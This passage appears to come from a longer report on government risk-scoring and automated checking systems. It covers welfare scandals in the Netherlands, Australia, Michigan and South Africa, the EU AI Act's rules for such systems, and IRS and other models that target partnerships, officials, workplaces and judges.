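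The real number of victims is uncertain. NPO Radio 1's *Omtzigt over de achtergehouden documenten toeslagenschandaal* gives an estimate of 26,000 parents and 70,000 children. Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026) reports that at least 20,000 parents received compensation they weren't entitled to, according to seven people close to the assessments who spoke to the newspaper NRC. Subtracting them from the 44,000 compensated parents leaves up to 24,000, close to the estimate of 26,000. The sources are anonymous, but NRC also saw internal emails and memos showing that senior officials and politicians ignored warnings about the problem. The mistaken payments helped delay money for the real victims, and the ministry won't ask for the payments back.

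Palmen wants to finish by the end of 2027. One foundation that handles claims for additional damage completes about 300 a month but would need to complete at least 675 to meet that deadline, according to Hart van Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in* (2026).

The tax authority reclaimed childcare benefit from one mother for 2007 and for every year from 2011 to 2017, according to a November 2026 court ruling. It deducted part of the money from her other benefits, including those for rent, health insurance and children. Each deduction left the family less to live on, and they fell into serious financial distress. Blik op nieuws' *Staat ook aansprakelijk voor schade die kinderen van specifieke toeslagenouder hebben geleden* reports that the court in The Hague held the state liable to her children as well, because the state should have foreseen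 the harm and considered their interests. The court called the case exceptional and stressed that the ruling doesn't cover every child of a victim.

The inquiries may not have covered all the relevant documents, so accounts of who knew what may still change. In spring 2026 the finance ministry rediscovered a "data vault" with tens of millions of documents about the scandal, according to Nieuws.nl's *Twijfels in Kamer over onderzoek Financiën naar datakluis* (2026). The responsible minister declined to report his officials to the police while it was unclear whether they had deliberately withheld documents (Nieuws.nl's *Eerenberg* (2026)).

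### Student grants: unequal checks without a learning model

The Dutch student finance agency, DUO, checked some groups of students more than others because of criteria that officials had written themselves. Students who live away from their parents get a larger grant, and DUO made home visits to catch those who only pretended to have moved out. From 2012 to 2023 it used a score that rose if a student was young, took a vocational course instead of attending university, or lived close to their parents.

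None of these facts is about origin, but students with a non-European migration background fit the profile more often. Journalists first noticed that nearly all the students lawyers were defending had a migration background. That was weak evidence, since people who hire a lawyer are not a random sample. The audit by Holstege and colleagues, who developed the bias-detection tool mentioned earlier, provided stronger evidence because it covered more than 250,000 students, and it confirmed the disparity between students of non-European and Dutch origin.

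DUO, the Dutch student finance agency, used a method to help select about 21,500 students for checks. In November 2024 the Data Protection Authority ruled that the method was discriminatory and unlawful, because DUO had never shown a good reason for its criteria. The government apologised and set aside €61 million to repay more than 10,000 of the students for fines and lost grant money.

Students don't have to show that they lived away from home to get a refund, so some refunds probably also go to students who had broken the rule. When an agency selects people unlawfully, it may be unable to rely even on the cases it got right.

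### SyRI: a system too secret to defend

A Dutch court had already ruled on a risk-scoring system, System Risk Indication (SyRI), in February 2020. SyRI let public bodies combine up to 17 categories of data, from taxes and benefits to housing and debts, to find people who might be committing benefit, tax or labour fraud. The government used it only in selected, mostly poor neighbourhoods. It would not disclose the risk model or the indicators, arguing that fraudsters could adapt to them, and it did not tell people when the system flagged them as a risk.

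Civil liberties groups challenged the SyRI legislation in the district court in The Hague. The court accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim and that the state may use new technology for it. But it held that the legislation violated the right to private life under the European Convention on Human Rights, because nobody outside the government could check how the system worked. The court itself could not test whether the system discriminated, and it treated this as a reason to rule against the state. The government did not appeal, and SyRI ended.

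The judgment allows governments to use risk scores, but one that links so much personal data must disclose enough for people and judges to examine the result. The IRS blacks out its selection criteria for the same reason the Dutch state gave, and it has never had to meet that European standard.

### Robodebt: a false debt from correct figures

In the cases so far, a score or profile selected people, and officials' later actions harmed them. Australia's Robodebt scheme instead demanded money directly on the basis of a data match. Between 2015 and 2019 it compared the earnings that people on benefits had reported to the welfare agency with those their employers had reported to the tax office. But benefits depended on earnings in each fortnight, while the tax office had totals for longer periods, often a full year. If the two didn't match and the person didn't supply better evidence, the system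 divided the tax office's total evenly over the fortnights.

To see how that creates a debt, suppose that, under simplified benefit rules, an unemployed person gets A$500 a fortnight and loses 50 cents of it for every dollar earned above A$100. A man earns A$1,200 a fortnight for the first half of the year and claims nothing. He then loses his job and claims the full benefit for the second half. His annual earnings are 13 × A$1,200 = A$15,600, an average of A$600 over the year's 26 fortnights.

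| Per fortnight, second half of the year | Reality | After averaging |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Earnings | A$0 | A$600 |
| Benefit due | A$500 | A$250 |
| Benefit paid | A$500 | A$500 |
| Overpayment | A$0 | A$250 |

Over 13 fortnights the alleged debt is A$3,250, even though the man and his employer have both reported everything correctly. Averaging is harmless for someone who earns the same amount all year, but it gives wrong results for people with casual or seasonal work, who are also the most likely to need benefits for part of a year.

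Australian law required the government to establish that a debt existed. Robodebt in effect required people to disprove the debt, often with payslips from jobs they had left years before. If they didn't respond, the debt was calculated from their averaged income, and they could also face a 10% penalty. The US Internal Revenue Service also treats silence as an admission of error when it audits by letter, but those audits start from a claim that already looks doubtful, whereas Robodebt could make a correct claim look doubtful.

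The Australian government conceded in a 2019 test case that a debt based on income averaging was invalid. It had unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million of it. A class action settled in 2021 confirmed refunds and the cancellation of the debts, and added A$112 million in compensation, a few hundred dollars per person. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million.

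The second payment followed the 2023 report of a Royal Commission, an inquiry with power to compel evidence. The Commission found that, before the scheme began, government lawyers had advised that averaging did not fit the law. The proposal to Cabinet nevertheless projected large savings and omitted the need for new legislation. The Commission heard from the mothers of two young men who had killed themselves after receiving debts. It also calculated that the scheme had cost the government over A$500 million more than it saved.

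### Michigan: automatic findings of fraud

In October 2013 the US state of Michigan introduced a system called MiDAS to find fraud in unemployment benefits. It, too, could spread a worker's pay evenly over a longer period, in this case a quarter, and then treat the worker as having hidden earnings in weeks without work. But accusations in Michigan were more serious because the system issued findings of fraud.

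When MiDAS found a discrepancy, it sent the person a questionnaire asking, among other things, whether they had intentionally given false information. It posted many of these to online accounts that people had stopped using when their benefits ended. If someone didn't answer within ten days, MiDAS could automatically find them guilty of fraud. The penalty was four times the disputed amount, on top of repayment, so a person accused of wrongly receiving $1,000 owed $5,000 plus interest. The state collected by taking wages and tax refunds.

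The agency later reviewed 22,427 fraud findings that the computer had made alone and withdrew 93% of them. It also reviewed about 31,000 in which staff had played some part, and 44% of those were wrong, so staff involvement did not reliably protect claimants. The difference between the two groups suggests that it helped, although staff may have handled easier cases.

These percentages describe accusations rather than all claimants, and most of the people MiDAS examined may never have been accused, so the percentages can't be compared with the official error rate for the EITC. The agency still looked successful by its own standards at the time, as the fund that received the penalties grew from a few million dollars to more than $150 million by 2016.

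Michigan agreed in 2017 to stop leaving fraud decisions to a computer system. It repaid about $21 million, but a refund years later was a poor remedy for people who had lost a home or gone bankrupt. In 2022 the state's Supreme Court held that people could sue the state for damages when it took their property without a fair process, and the state then agreed to a $20 million settlement.

### South Africa: a bank check that no evidence could overcome

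South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant pays R370 a month (roughly US$20) to about eight million adults under 60 with almost no income. The government created the grant during the Covid-19 pandemic and designed the checks to be fast. People apply online, and an automated system compares their details with government databases and queries their banks each month for the amount of money that came in. If the total exceeds R624, the system rejects the person for that month.

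Unlike Robodebt, which assigned income to the wrong weeks, the bank check can count the same money twice because it includes every deposit, whatever it was for. If a woman earns R1,200 from casual work and sends R700 of it to her unemployed brother, the system records R1,200 for her and R700 for him, and rejects both. Together they had only R1,200, or R600 each, which is below the limit.

*Systemic exclusion from a South African social assistance transfer* (Howson, Baduza and colleagues, 2025) surveyed poor adults who had missed the grant in at least one of three months. It compared the agency's reasons for rejecting people with what people reported about themselves.

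| Ground for rejection | Share of rejections on this ground | Share to whom it applied, according to the survey |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Has another source of income | 71.0% | 24.1% |
| Failed the identity check | 10.6% | 2.5% |
| Registered for unemployment insurance | 6.0% | 3.3% |
| Registered for student aid | 4.2% | 0% |

People who had failed the bank check described about 230 deposits. Only 31 were pay for work, while 51 were money they had received for somebody else, such as a mother whose bank card was lost. The survey relies on self-reported income, and the researchers work for the Institute for Economic Justice, a think tank that was suing the government over the grant. They chose people who had missed the grant, so the results can't be used to estimate an error rate for all applicants. But the results show how the checks go wrong, and the government admits some of the faults.

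The only national estimate in the court papers comes from a 2021 research report cited by the think tank and its fellow applicant. Officials had told the researchers that the unemployment data were one to two years old. Given how often people change jobs, the report suggested that the system might be rejecting 35% of eligible people, or 4.5 million out of 13 million. That figure is an extrapolation and predates the present rules.

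People couldn't explain the deposits on appeal, because the regulations barred new evidence and the agency only repeated the same checks. In the survey, 84% of applicants had appealed at least once, and only 5.3% had ever won. The applicants in the court case said that 99% of appeals were rejected, according to Roberts (2026) in *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal*. May (2026) reports that one woman told the court she had received the grant for nearly two years until a bank check ended it in January 2023.

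In January 2025, in *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development*, Judge Twala (2025) found both kinds of automatic check unconstitutional, along with the online-only application and the ban on new evidence. He defined income as money that a person receives regularly from work, business or investments, which excludes gifts and money held for others. He said it was absurd to expect applicants to keep the government's own databases up to date. He ordered plans to fix late payments and to raise the grant and the income limit.

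The judge also found that the government was using the checks for an "ulterior purpose", to exclude eligible people and save money. Over 18.3 million people qualified, but the government had budgeted for only 10.5 million. When it tightened the rules in 2022, applications fell from 15.8 million to 8.1 million and approvals from 10.9 million to 5.6 million. It had also kept using databases that both sides in the case accepted were unreliable. The judge's inference is reasonable, but the evidence of motive is less direct than in Australia, where the Royal Commission had the advice and Cabinet papers. The 2022 change also lowered the income limit from R595 to R350, so faulty checks can't account for the entire fall in approvals.

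The Supreme Court of Appeal heard the government's appeal on 25 August 2026. According to *Judges Grill Treasury On SRD Grant* (Damons, 2026), the government's lawyers argued that any system needs safeguards against fraud and that no other method could cope with about 15 million people. They accepted that outdated data could wrongly exclude people but said those people could appeal. They also said the changes would cost R93 billion to R139 billion a year. The applicants replied that this was the cost of the largest possible expansion, and that a R20 increase in the grant had cost about R2 billion.

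The court had not ruled by 25 November 2026, according to *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant* (Damons, 2026). The checks continue in the meantime and may extend to other grants. According to a briefing by the campaign group UBIC (2025), the South African Treasury has made it a condition that the welfare agency apply bank checks, database checks and fraud-risk profiling to older grants too, including those for children, pensioners and disabled people.

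### How typical these cases are

Nobody knows what share of risk-scoring or automatic checking systems cause harm on this scale. These cases are famous because they went badly wrong in countries where claimants could sue, journalists could investigate and governments eventually released their records. They could make the problem look more common than it is, because an agency that quickly corrects a modest number of mistakes doesn't get a royal commission. They could also make it look less common, because great harm done in secret may not lead to one either.

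These cases also can't show which features cause a scandal. All these governments wanted to save money, and most made people prove their innocence, but the same is true of many agencies that have had no scandal. Finding out whether a recovery target makes wrongful accusations more likely would require comparing agencies with and without one, including those that have had no scandal.

A parent who has unfairly lost a benefit can go to court, but taxpayers don't sue because the authority failed to audit someone wealthy. Case law will therefore cover far more poor people who were wrongly suspected than wealthy people who were wrongly passed over, even if failing to audit the wealthy costs the public more.

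### What European law now requires

The EU's data protection rules on automated decisions apply to both tax and benefits, while its AI Act adds duties that differ between the two.

The EU AI Act classifies a system as high-risk if public authorities use it to judge who is eligible for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, withdraw or reclaim them. Developers of such a system must manage its risks, examine the training data for bias, keep technical documentation and design it so that people can oversee it. An authority must assess the system's effects on fundamental rights before using it, and must register it in an EU database. People significantly affected by a decision can ask for an explanation of the system's role in it.

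The Act does not list tax administration as high-risk, and its preamble says that systems tax and customs authorities use for administrative proceedings should not count as high-risk law enforcement tools.

| Use of AI by a public authority | High-risk under the AI Act? |
| --- | --- |
| Deciding whether a parent is entitled to a benefit | Yes |
| Deciding whether to reclaim that benefit | Yes |
| Choosing which benefit claims to check | Probably, but the text doesn't mention it expressly |
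| Choosing which tax returns to audit | Generally no |

An agency might argue that a model for choosing whom to check doesn't judge eligibility. The EU AI Act exempts some systems that do only preparatory work from its high-risk rules, but never those that profile individuals, which risk scores do. Courts have not yet settled the question.

The distinction protects benefit claimants more than taxpayers, which makes sense given who was harmed in the Dutch case. It also leaves low earners with less protection when an authority audits their tax returns. A tax credit like the EITC would be hard to place in either category. The Dutch childcare benefit would presumably count as a benefit even though the tax authority pays it, because the Act classifies systems by what they do.

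An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed all the high-risk duties for systems of this kind to 2 December 2027, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

Even then, the Act will cover only systems that infer how to produce their results. Its preamble excludes systems that only follow rules written entirely by people. The Dutch childcare model learned from data, so the Act would cover it. The Act probably would not cover DUO's fixed criteria, an averaging formula like Robodebt's, or a bank check that rejects everyone above R624. People harmed by such systems would have to rely on data protection, equality and administrative law, as the Dutch students did.

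## Studies of risk scoring aimed at companies, officials and the wealthy

Most of the people harmed in the court cases had little money or power. Researchers and agencies have also built models to check companies, public officials and wealthy taxpayers. In simulations covering corruption, workplace safety and water pollution, such models did much better than existing practice. A real deployment has had worse results so far. The IRS has used AI to select some of the largest US partnerships for audit, and most of the completed audits found nothing to correct.

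A model can only learn to find wrongdoing that earlier checks recognised, and wrongdoing is much harder to recognise in a layered partnership than in a factory's safety record.

### What random audits miss at the top

Random audits detect evasion poorly among the very rich, so finding little of it does not show that they are honest. *Tax Evasion at the Top of the Income Distribution* (Guyton, Langetieg and colleagues, 2025) pooled 105,167 random audits of individual returns for 2006 to 2013. Examiners found that people had left out 4% of all income. The share was 4% to 5% through most of the income distribution but only 0.6% in the top 0.01%.

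The IRS's ordinary audits show that the random audits' estimate of evasion by the top 0.01%, less than 0.05% of the tax they owed, must be too low. Each year the IRS audited about 17% of this group, and examiners proposed an average of $967 million in extra tax. Even if everyone else in the group had evaded nothing, the group would have evaded at least 1.2% of the tax it owed. Some of the proposed tax may have been overturned on appeal, but appeals would have had to eliminate about 96% of it to bring the two figures into line.

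Hidden foreign accounts are part of the explanation. After the US began a crackdown on offshore evasion in 2008, tens of thousands of people disclosed theirs. The researchers identified 98 participants in the disclosure programme whom examiners had earlier checked for unreported foreign accounts during random audits. The examiners had caught fewer than five. This sample is small, but nearly 7% of the top 0.01% appeared on the researchers' lists of likely offshore evaders, far more than the random audits suggested. Foreign accounts are probably easier to detect now, because a law that took effect in 2014 requires outside parties to report them.

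Private businesses are a bigger problem. Examiners who audit a business owner at random seldom check the books of the owner's partnership or S corporation, two types of business that pass their profits to their owners' tax returns. They found 5% of income from such businesses unreported, compared with 37% of income from sole proprietorships, whose books they do check. The IRS also audited 4,515 randomly selected S corporations directly for 2003 and 2004, and found about 20% of their net income unreported. The top 0.01% received around 45% of their reported income through partnerships and S corporations in 2007. The IRS last ran a random audit programme for partnerships in 1982.

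In the random audits alone, the top 1% accounted for 11.4% of unreported income. Guyton and colleagues estimate that adding offshore and business evasion raises that share by 9 to 33 percentage points. The range is wide because they had to make assumptions about evasion that nobody has measured directly.

Evasion that audits miss distorts risk scores as well as statistics, because the agency records people who hid income as compliant. Suppose half the owners of layered partnerships hide income, but examiners detect only one in ten of them. The records will show an error rate of 5%. If 20% of sole proprietors hide income and examiners catch them all, a model trained on these records will rate sole proprietors as four times as risky. More random audits of the same kind would make the estimate more precise but wouldn't correct it.

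Guyton and colleagues also offer a theory of why rich people's evasion is harder to detect. Concealment has a fixed cost, such as an adviser's fee for setting up a chain of companies, and this is worth paying only if a lot of tax is at stake. In a simplified version, let T be the tax someone evades, f the penalty rate and K the cost of concealment, which lowers the chance of getting caught from p to q. Paying for concealment makes financial sense if

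(p − q)(1 + f)T > K

If concealment costs $50,000 and cuts the chance of getting caught from 20% to 2%, and the penalty is 20% on top of the tax owed, concealment is worthwhile for anyone evading more than about $231,000 in tax. For someone evading $20,000, it would cost more than it saves. Raising the audit rate increases the chance of catching unconcealed evasion, which makes concealment more attractive unless the agency also gets better at detecting concealed evasion.

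### Large partnerships

In its 2023 report on the IRS's partnership audits, GAO studied partnerships with at least 100 partners and $100 million in assets. Their number grew almost sevenfold from 2002 to 2019, when there were 20,052. Most were in finance or property. A partnership can own a share of another partnership, which owns a share of a third, and an increasing number of large partnerships have 20 or more of these tiers. Tracing a profit to the person who owes tax on it can take a lot of work, even if nobody is hiding anything.

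| Tax year | Large partnerships audited | Audits with no change | Large corporations audited | Audits with no change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2010 | 1.4% | 75% | 25.6% | 34% |
| 2014 | 0.4% | 83% | 22.3% | 37% |
| 2018 | 0.3% | 96% | 8.6% | 58% |

From 2010 to 2018, almost 81% of large partnership audits changed nothing, more than double the rate for large corporations. GAO's *Large Partnerships* (2014) had already found that few large partnerships were audited and that most of those audits changed nothing.

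A high no-change rate could mean that large partnerships mostly obey the law or, as GAO points out, that the IRS lacks the skills to find what is wrong. Examiners may also run out of time. The IRS generally has three years from the filing of a return to assess more tax, and audits ended on average 1,090 days after filing, five days short of the limit. An audit took 345 hours of examiners' time, about 12 times as long as the average in-person audit of an individual.

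When audits did change something, GAO found that the average change lowered the partnership's income by $264,000. But a 2024 study that the IRS took part in found that audits of complex partnerships bring in $20 for every dollar spent, according to TIGTA's *The IRS Has Yet to Develop a Successful Strategy* (2026). The figures may conflict partly because GAO's average covers income on the partnership's own return, whereas the tax usually depends on the partners' circumstances. For instance, if an audit moves $1 million of profit from a tax-exempt partner to a taxable one, the partnership's total income stays the same but the taxable partner owes more tax.

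### How few audits lead to bad selection

The IRS audited only 54 large partnerships for 2019. If about 19% of those audits changed a return, as in earlier years, they produced about ten examples of errors, too few for a model to learn much about thousands of varied partnerships. Poor selection leads to more audits that find nothing, which makes it hard to justify spending more on audits.

The same shortage makes it hard to tell whether a new model is better than the old one. Suppose it would raise the share of audits that find something from 19% to 30%, a large improvement. To have an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual level of statistical confidence, the IRS would need about 240 audits chosen by the new model and 240 by the old. At 54 audits a year, that would take almost nine years, and both partnerships and tax law would change in that time.

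The IRS has tried to avoid this problem by relying on staff judgement. Its first partnership model, introduced in 2006, was trained to imitate the employees who decide which returns deserve an audit. This requires no audit results, but the model also misses whatever those employees overlook. A second model, in use since 2018, compares returns with one another and over time, and staff decide how much weight each comparison gets. The IRS used it to review almost 250,000 partnership returns for 2020, and by April 2023 had begun work on nearly 400 of those it rated high-risk.

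GAO found that the IRS had not tested the assumptions behind this model or its successor against audit results. The IRS also had not developed either model on a representative sample of returns, because officials thought that would cost too much. The 2018 model's assumption that unusual returns are suspicious looks particularly doubtful, because the research the IRS cited to support the model suggests that partnerships copy rivals who get away with paying less tax. If a tax dodge becomes common in an industry, returns that use it will look normal and honest ones may stand out.

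Since then, IRS experts have reviewed a random sample of 51 returns that the newest model rated as having no risk. GAO accepted this as carrying out its recommendation on sampling. The review was useful, but the sample was small. Even if the experts had found no problems in the 51 returns, as many as 6% of all such returns could still have had them, and a review doesn't uncover everything a full audit might. GAO's recommendation to test the models against audit results was still open in 2026. The IRS said in February that it was assembling the data and aimed to update the models by the end of September.

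### The first results of AI selection

The newest model, Large Partnership Compliance, has two parts. A machine-learning program looks for entries that are unusual compared with other partnerships' returns, such as very high expenses. Specialists in tax law and accounting also list transactions they consider risky, and their weights help determine the final score. The IRS first used the model in April 2023, on returns for 2021.

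The IRS analysed 282,884 returns from partnerships with more than $10 million in assets and identified 1,617 of the largest for consideration. Staff looked more closely at 150 from different industries. The IRS chose 78 for audit and later added four because of related transactions. The 82 partnerships averaged more than $10 billion in assets, according to TIGTA's *The IRS Could Leverage Examination Results* (2025).

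By the end of 2025, the IRS had closed 36 of the 82 cases, 33 of them (92%) with no change. Another 43 audits were in progress, and three had no examiner yet. TIGTA concluded that the IRS may need to refine the model further.

It's too early to call the model a failure. Audits that find nothing tend to close sooner, so the first results probably look worse than the final ones will. If every remaining case led to a change, the no-change rate would fall to 40%, and if none did, it would be 96%. GAO's figure of 96% for 2018 returns is also preliminary, because only 28 of 58 audits had closed. So far, selection by AI has done about as badly as what came before it.

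A high no-change rate can also be acceptable if the successful audits bring in enough money. In a pilot, the IRS found that a new model for selecting individual returns would yield more tax per hour of examiners' time but also more audits that end without a change. This fits the simulations in which predicting the amount of unpaid tax raised more money and led to more audits of compliant people. The published partnership results don't include the money raised, so it is unclear whether the same is true of partnership audits.

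The IRS tested the partnership model but didn't run a pilot before using it. A pilot could have compared the partnerships the model selected with some drawn at random. A similar no-change rate in both groups would have meant the problem was the model or the audits themselves. If auditors had found a lot of noncompliance in the random group, the model would clearly have been selecting the wrong partnerships.

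Since March 2021, the IRS has also used a model to help select corporations with $10 million to $250 million in assets for audit. Like the newer models for individual returns, it looks for entries that don't fit the rest of the return. Staff then review the results, and the IRS uses the returns to train new examiners. Nearly half of the audits of these corporations under an earlier method found nothing. The IRS has no separate data on the results of audits selected by the new model, so nobody knows whether it is better than the earlier method.

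The IRS also missed some partnerships because it ran the partnership model only once for 2021, so 2,204 returns that came in after February 2023 were never scored. It has agreed to run the model several times a year.

A separate IRS project needed no AI. A partnership's balance sheet at the end of one year should match the one at the start of the next, and the partnership has to explain any difference. In October 2023 the IRS wrote to 483 partnerships whose balance sheets didn't match. Of these, 163 didn't reply and 182 sent explanations that the IRS rejected. The IRS could have audited all 345 but audited none. Two employees had to review each reply one after the other, which used up much of the time left, and in April 2024 managers decided to assign their staff to other work. The partnerships that didn't reply faced no consequences, whereas people who claim the Earned Income Tax Credit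 lose it if they ignore an IRS letter.

The IRS unit that audits partnerships had 1,079 employees in January 2025 and lost more than a fifth of them by December. The agency had hoped to raise the audit rate for partnerships with over $10 million in assets from 0.1% for 2019 to 1% for 2026, but now has to reconsider that goal.

### Language models and other tools that read documents

Even after the right partnership is chosen, someone has to read its agreements, accounts and ownership records. Language models, the technology behind chatbots, could take over some of this reading. Tracing ownership through 20 tiers of partnerships is slow for a person, but it mostly involves finding facts in documents and multiplying shares. If a trust owns 40% of a partnership that owns half of a second one, the trust's share of the second is 20%.

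This kind of task is also much easier to test than a risk score. An examiner can check whether a tool identified the right owner, but nobody may ever learn whether a partnership that passed an audit was hiding income.

There is little evidence yet on how well such tools work in real audits. GAO describes several at the IRS. One reviews the agency's own contract records for compliance with procurement and transparency rules, a rare example of AI that checks officials. Another analyses past appeals to improve future audits, and criminal investigators have a chatbot that explains cryptocurrency transactions. GAO does not report how accurate any of them are or whether they have led to more tax being collected or more prosecutions.

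A tool that reads documents is also limited to the documents an agency has. It may detect that two filings contradict each other, but it can't find a foreign account that appears in neither.

### Raising revenue without losing sight of the whole population

One way to get better data without giving up much revenue is the partly random selection that Henderson and colleagues designed, called Adaptive Bin Sampling. It works in four steps:

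1. A model predicts the unpaid tax on each return.
2. The method converts each prediction into a score between 0 and 1.
3. It groups returns with similar scores into bins.
4. It repeatedly picks a bin, favouring those with high average scores, and draws a return at random from it.

In one version, the score for a return with predicted unpaid tax r is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(r − κ)))

Here κ is the lowest prediction among the returns the agency would select if it simply took those with the highest predictions, and α controls how strongly selection favours risky returns. If α is close to zero, every return gets nearly the same score and selection is almost random. Raising α concentrates audits on the returns with the highest predictions.

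With N returns in the population, the method's estimate of average unpaid tax is

(1/N) Σ (unpaid tax found ÷ chance of selection)

where the sum covers the audited returns. Take a made-up population of 1,000 returns. The 100 risky ones have an average error of $5,000 and the other 900 an average of $200, so the true average is $680. The agency audits 50 of the risky returns, a chance of one in two, and nine of the others, a chance of one in 100. If the audited returns are typical, each risky one counts as two and each of the others as 100:

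(50 × $5,000 × 2 + 9 × $200 × 100) ÷ 1,000 = $680

The drawback is that the estimate depends heavily on the nine audits. If one of them happened to turn up an error of $20,000 instead of $200, the estimate would rise by almost $2,000.

The researchers tested the method on random audits from 2006 to 2014, which they treated as the whole population. Each year the simulated agency could audit 600 of more than 10,000 returns, and it had to wait a year for the results. They repeated the simulation with 20 different samples.

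| Method | Unpaid tax found | Average error of the population estimate | Variation between samples | No-change rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fully random | $12.7 million | 1.5% | 14.7% | 53.1% |
| Highest predictions only | $43.6 million | 16.4% | 8.8% | 36.5% |
| Adaptive bins, most revenue | $41.5 million | 0.4% | 31.0% | 37.6% |
| Adaptive bins, less variation | $40.5 million | 0.6% | 24.5% | 38.3% |

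The bin method found more than three times as much unpaid tax as random audits, and nearly as much as taking the highest predictions. Its population estimates were also right on average. The revenue differences between the last three rows are small enough to be due to chance.

In any one sample, though, the bin method's estimate could be off by a quarter or more, and the estimate based on the highest predictions was often closer to the truth despite its bias. But the bin method's errors tend to cancel out over several years, while the other method's bias remains. The legal duty to estimate improper payments also makes a method with a known bias hard to accept.

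Among high earners, the more lucrative methods selected more people with incomes over $1 million. They also selected many people who reported less than $200,000 in income but had more than that on their business or farm forms. These results are encouraging for anyone who wants more audits of the wealthy, but the bin method can correct only for the agency's choice of returns, not for what examiners missed.

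It would also work poorly for a group as small as the 82 partnerships. If the variation shrinks with the square root of the number of audits, as it usually does, cutting the number from 600 to 82 would raise the variation from 24.5% to about 66%. Partnerships probably differ from one another more than individuals do, so the real figure could be higher. A sample of 240 random partnership audits at 345 hours each would occupy about 40 examiners for a year, which would be a substantial commitment for a shrinking unit but not impossible.

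### Corrupt officials, unsafe workplaces and polluters

Brazil has much better data for a model aimed at officials. Starting in 2003, its federal government used public lotteries to choose which municipalities to audit for misuse of federal money. Because the selection was random, the audited municipalities resembled the others, and the results don't reflect earlier suspicions about particular mayors. Ash, Galletta and Giommoni (2021) combined these audits with detailed municipal budgets in *A Machine Learning Approach to Analyze and Support Anti-Corruption Policy*.

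They trained a model made of many decision trees, the same general type as Rotterdam's welfare model, to predict from a municipality's budget whether auditors would find corruption. They tested it on municipalities that were not in the training data. In their simulation, the same number of audits would have found almost twice as many corrupt municipalities if auditors had gone to the places with the highest predicted risk instead of choosing by lottery. That is a bigger improvement on random selection than Rotterdam reported for its model.

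The simulation can't show how mayors would respond once they knew about the model. Some might move spending between budget lines to look less suspicious. The lottery also gives every mayor in the draw a reason to worry, which mayors with clean-looking budgets would lose if the government relied on the model alone. Keeping part of the lottery would address this and provide new data for the model.

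*Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) examines workplace inspections by the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA). One OSHA programme inspected workplaces with high injury rates and allocated some of the inspections at random, so the researchers could compare similar workplaces that did and didn't get an inspection. Each inspection prevented an average of 2.4 serious injuries over the next five years, a fall of 9%.

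In simulations, OSHA could have prevented more than twice as many injuries by inspecting the workplaces where a model predicted an inspection would prevent the most injuries. Choosing the workplaces with the most predicted injuries would have worked nearly as well, but the two methods can favor different workplaces. If an inspection would cut injuries from 30 to 29 at one factory and from 15 to 10 at another, inspecting the second prevents more injuries even though the first is more dangerous. Most tax and benefit models rank people by their predicted errors, not by how much a check would change.

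Employers report the injury data themselves. Those who know that high numbers attract inspectors have an incentive to report fewer injuries, and a model trained on those reports would be less likely to select employers who underreport.

*Machine Learning for Environmental Monitoring* (Hino, Benami and Brooks, 2018) predicted which US facilities would fail an inspection under the Clean Water Act. Inspectors visit only a small share of the more than 300,000 facilities each year. Sending them to the facilities with the highest predicted risk could uncover over seven times as many violations as existing practice. But this would leave many facilities with no chance of an inspection and ignore each state's separate inspection budget. When the researchers gave every facility a minimum chance of inspection and kept each state within its budget, the estimate fell to about twice as many violations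 as existing practice.

The lower figure is a better guide to what an agency could achieve, but it is also uncertain. The model was trained on past inspections, which officials had chosen for their own reasons, so the selective labels problem applies.

### Which conditions matter most

| Who the agency checks | Random checks to learn from | Evidence on the model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Brazilian municipalities | Yes, by lottery | Simulation: almost twice as many corrupt municipalities found |
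| US workplaces | Yes, among those with high injury rates | Simulation: more than twice as many injuries prevented |
| US water polluters | No | Simulation: about twice as many violations found, within practical limits |
| US individual taxpayers | Yes, but they miss much evasion at the top | Simulation: over three times as much unpaid tax found as by random audits |
| Largest US partnerships | None since 1982 | Real use: 33 of the first 36 closed cases unchanged |

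The comparisons in the last column aren't equivalent, because selection by lottery is easier to beat than experienced inspectors, and real use is a harder test than a simulation. Still, models don't fail just because the target is powerful. A mayor or a factory owner may have plenty of influence, but a municipality publishes its budget in a standard format, and an inspector can see an unguarded machine in one visit.

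An agency that can carry out thousands of short inspections will soon discover whether its model works. But when audits take 345 hours and nearly two years, the agency may not notice a mistake in the model until it has already used the model to choose the next few years' cases.

Lawsuits seem to matter less than one might expect in partnership audits. Just over 1% of large partnership audits went to the IRS's appeals office. Most of the others had nothing to appeal, since four in five audits ended without a change. A partnership with a complicated structure doesn't need to win in court if the IRS can't work out what it owes within three years. Taxpayers agreed to extend the deadline in fewer than 1% of these audits, and the IRS doesn't record how many it closed because time was running out.

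## Arguments for and against turning AI-assisted oversight on powerful actors

Some researchers and campaigners want governments to use risk scoring on companies, officials and the wealthy. The idea of scrutinizing powerful people predates this technology. In a 1972 essay, the American anthropologist Laura Nader pointed out that her colleagues mostly studied people with little power. She urged them to "study up" by looking at the people and institutions that govern everyone else, which would lead them to ask why some people are rich as well as why others are poor. She also recognized that this is difficult in practice because powerful people can refuse to let researchers in.

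### A risk score for judges

Barabas and colleagues (2020), in *Studying Up*, applied Nader's idea to algorithms. American courts use risk scores to help decide whether to release defendants before trial, and these scores typically predict whether a defendant will miss a court date. Barabas and colleagues instead scored judges, using a model that predicts whether a judge will set bail, the payment that secures a defendant's release, higher than the defendant can afford.

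*The Judicial Risk Assessment Development Process* describes how a team built a risk assessment of judges. Its target was "failure to adhere" to the US Constitution, a name modeled on "failure to appear", the courts' term for a missed hearing. In the jurisdiction the team studied, a judge must decide on bail within 24 hours of an arrest and review the decision if the defendant is still in jail 24 hours later. The team counted any decision that kept someone in jail for more than 48 hours as a failure. It also searched the web for judges' ages, marital status and education, because courts collect such facts about defendants but not about judges.

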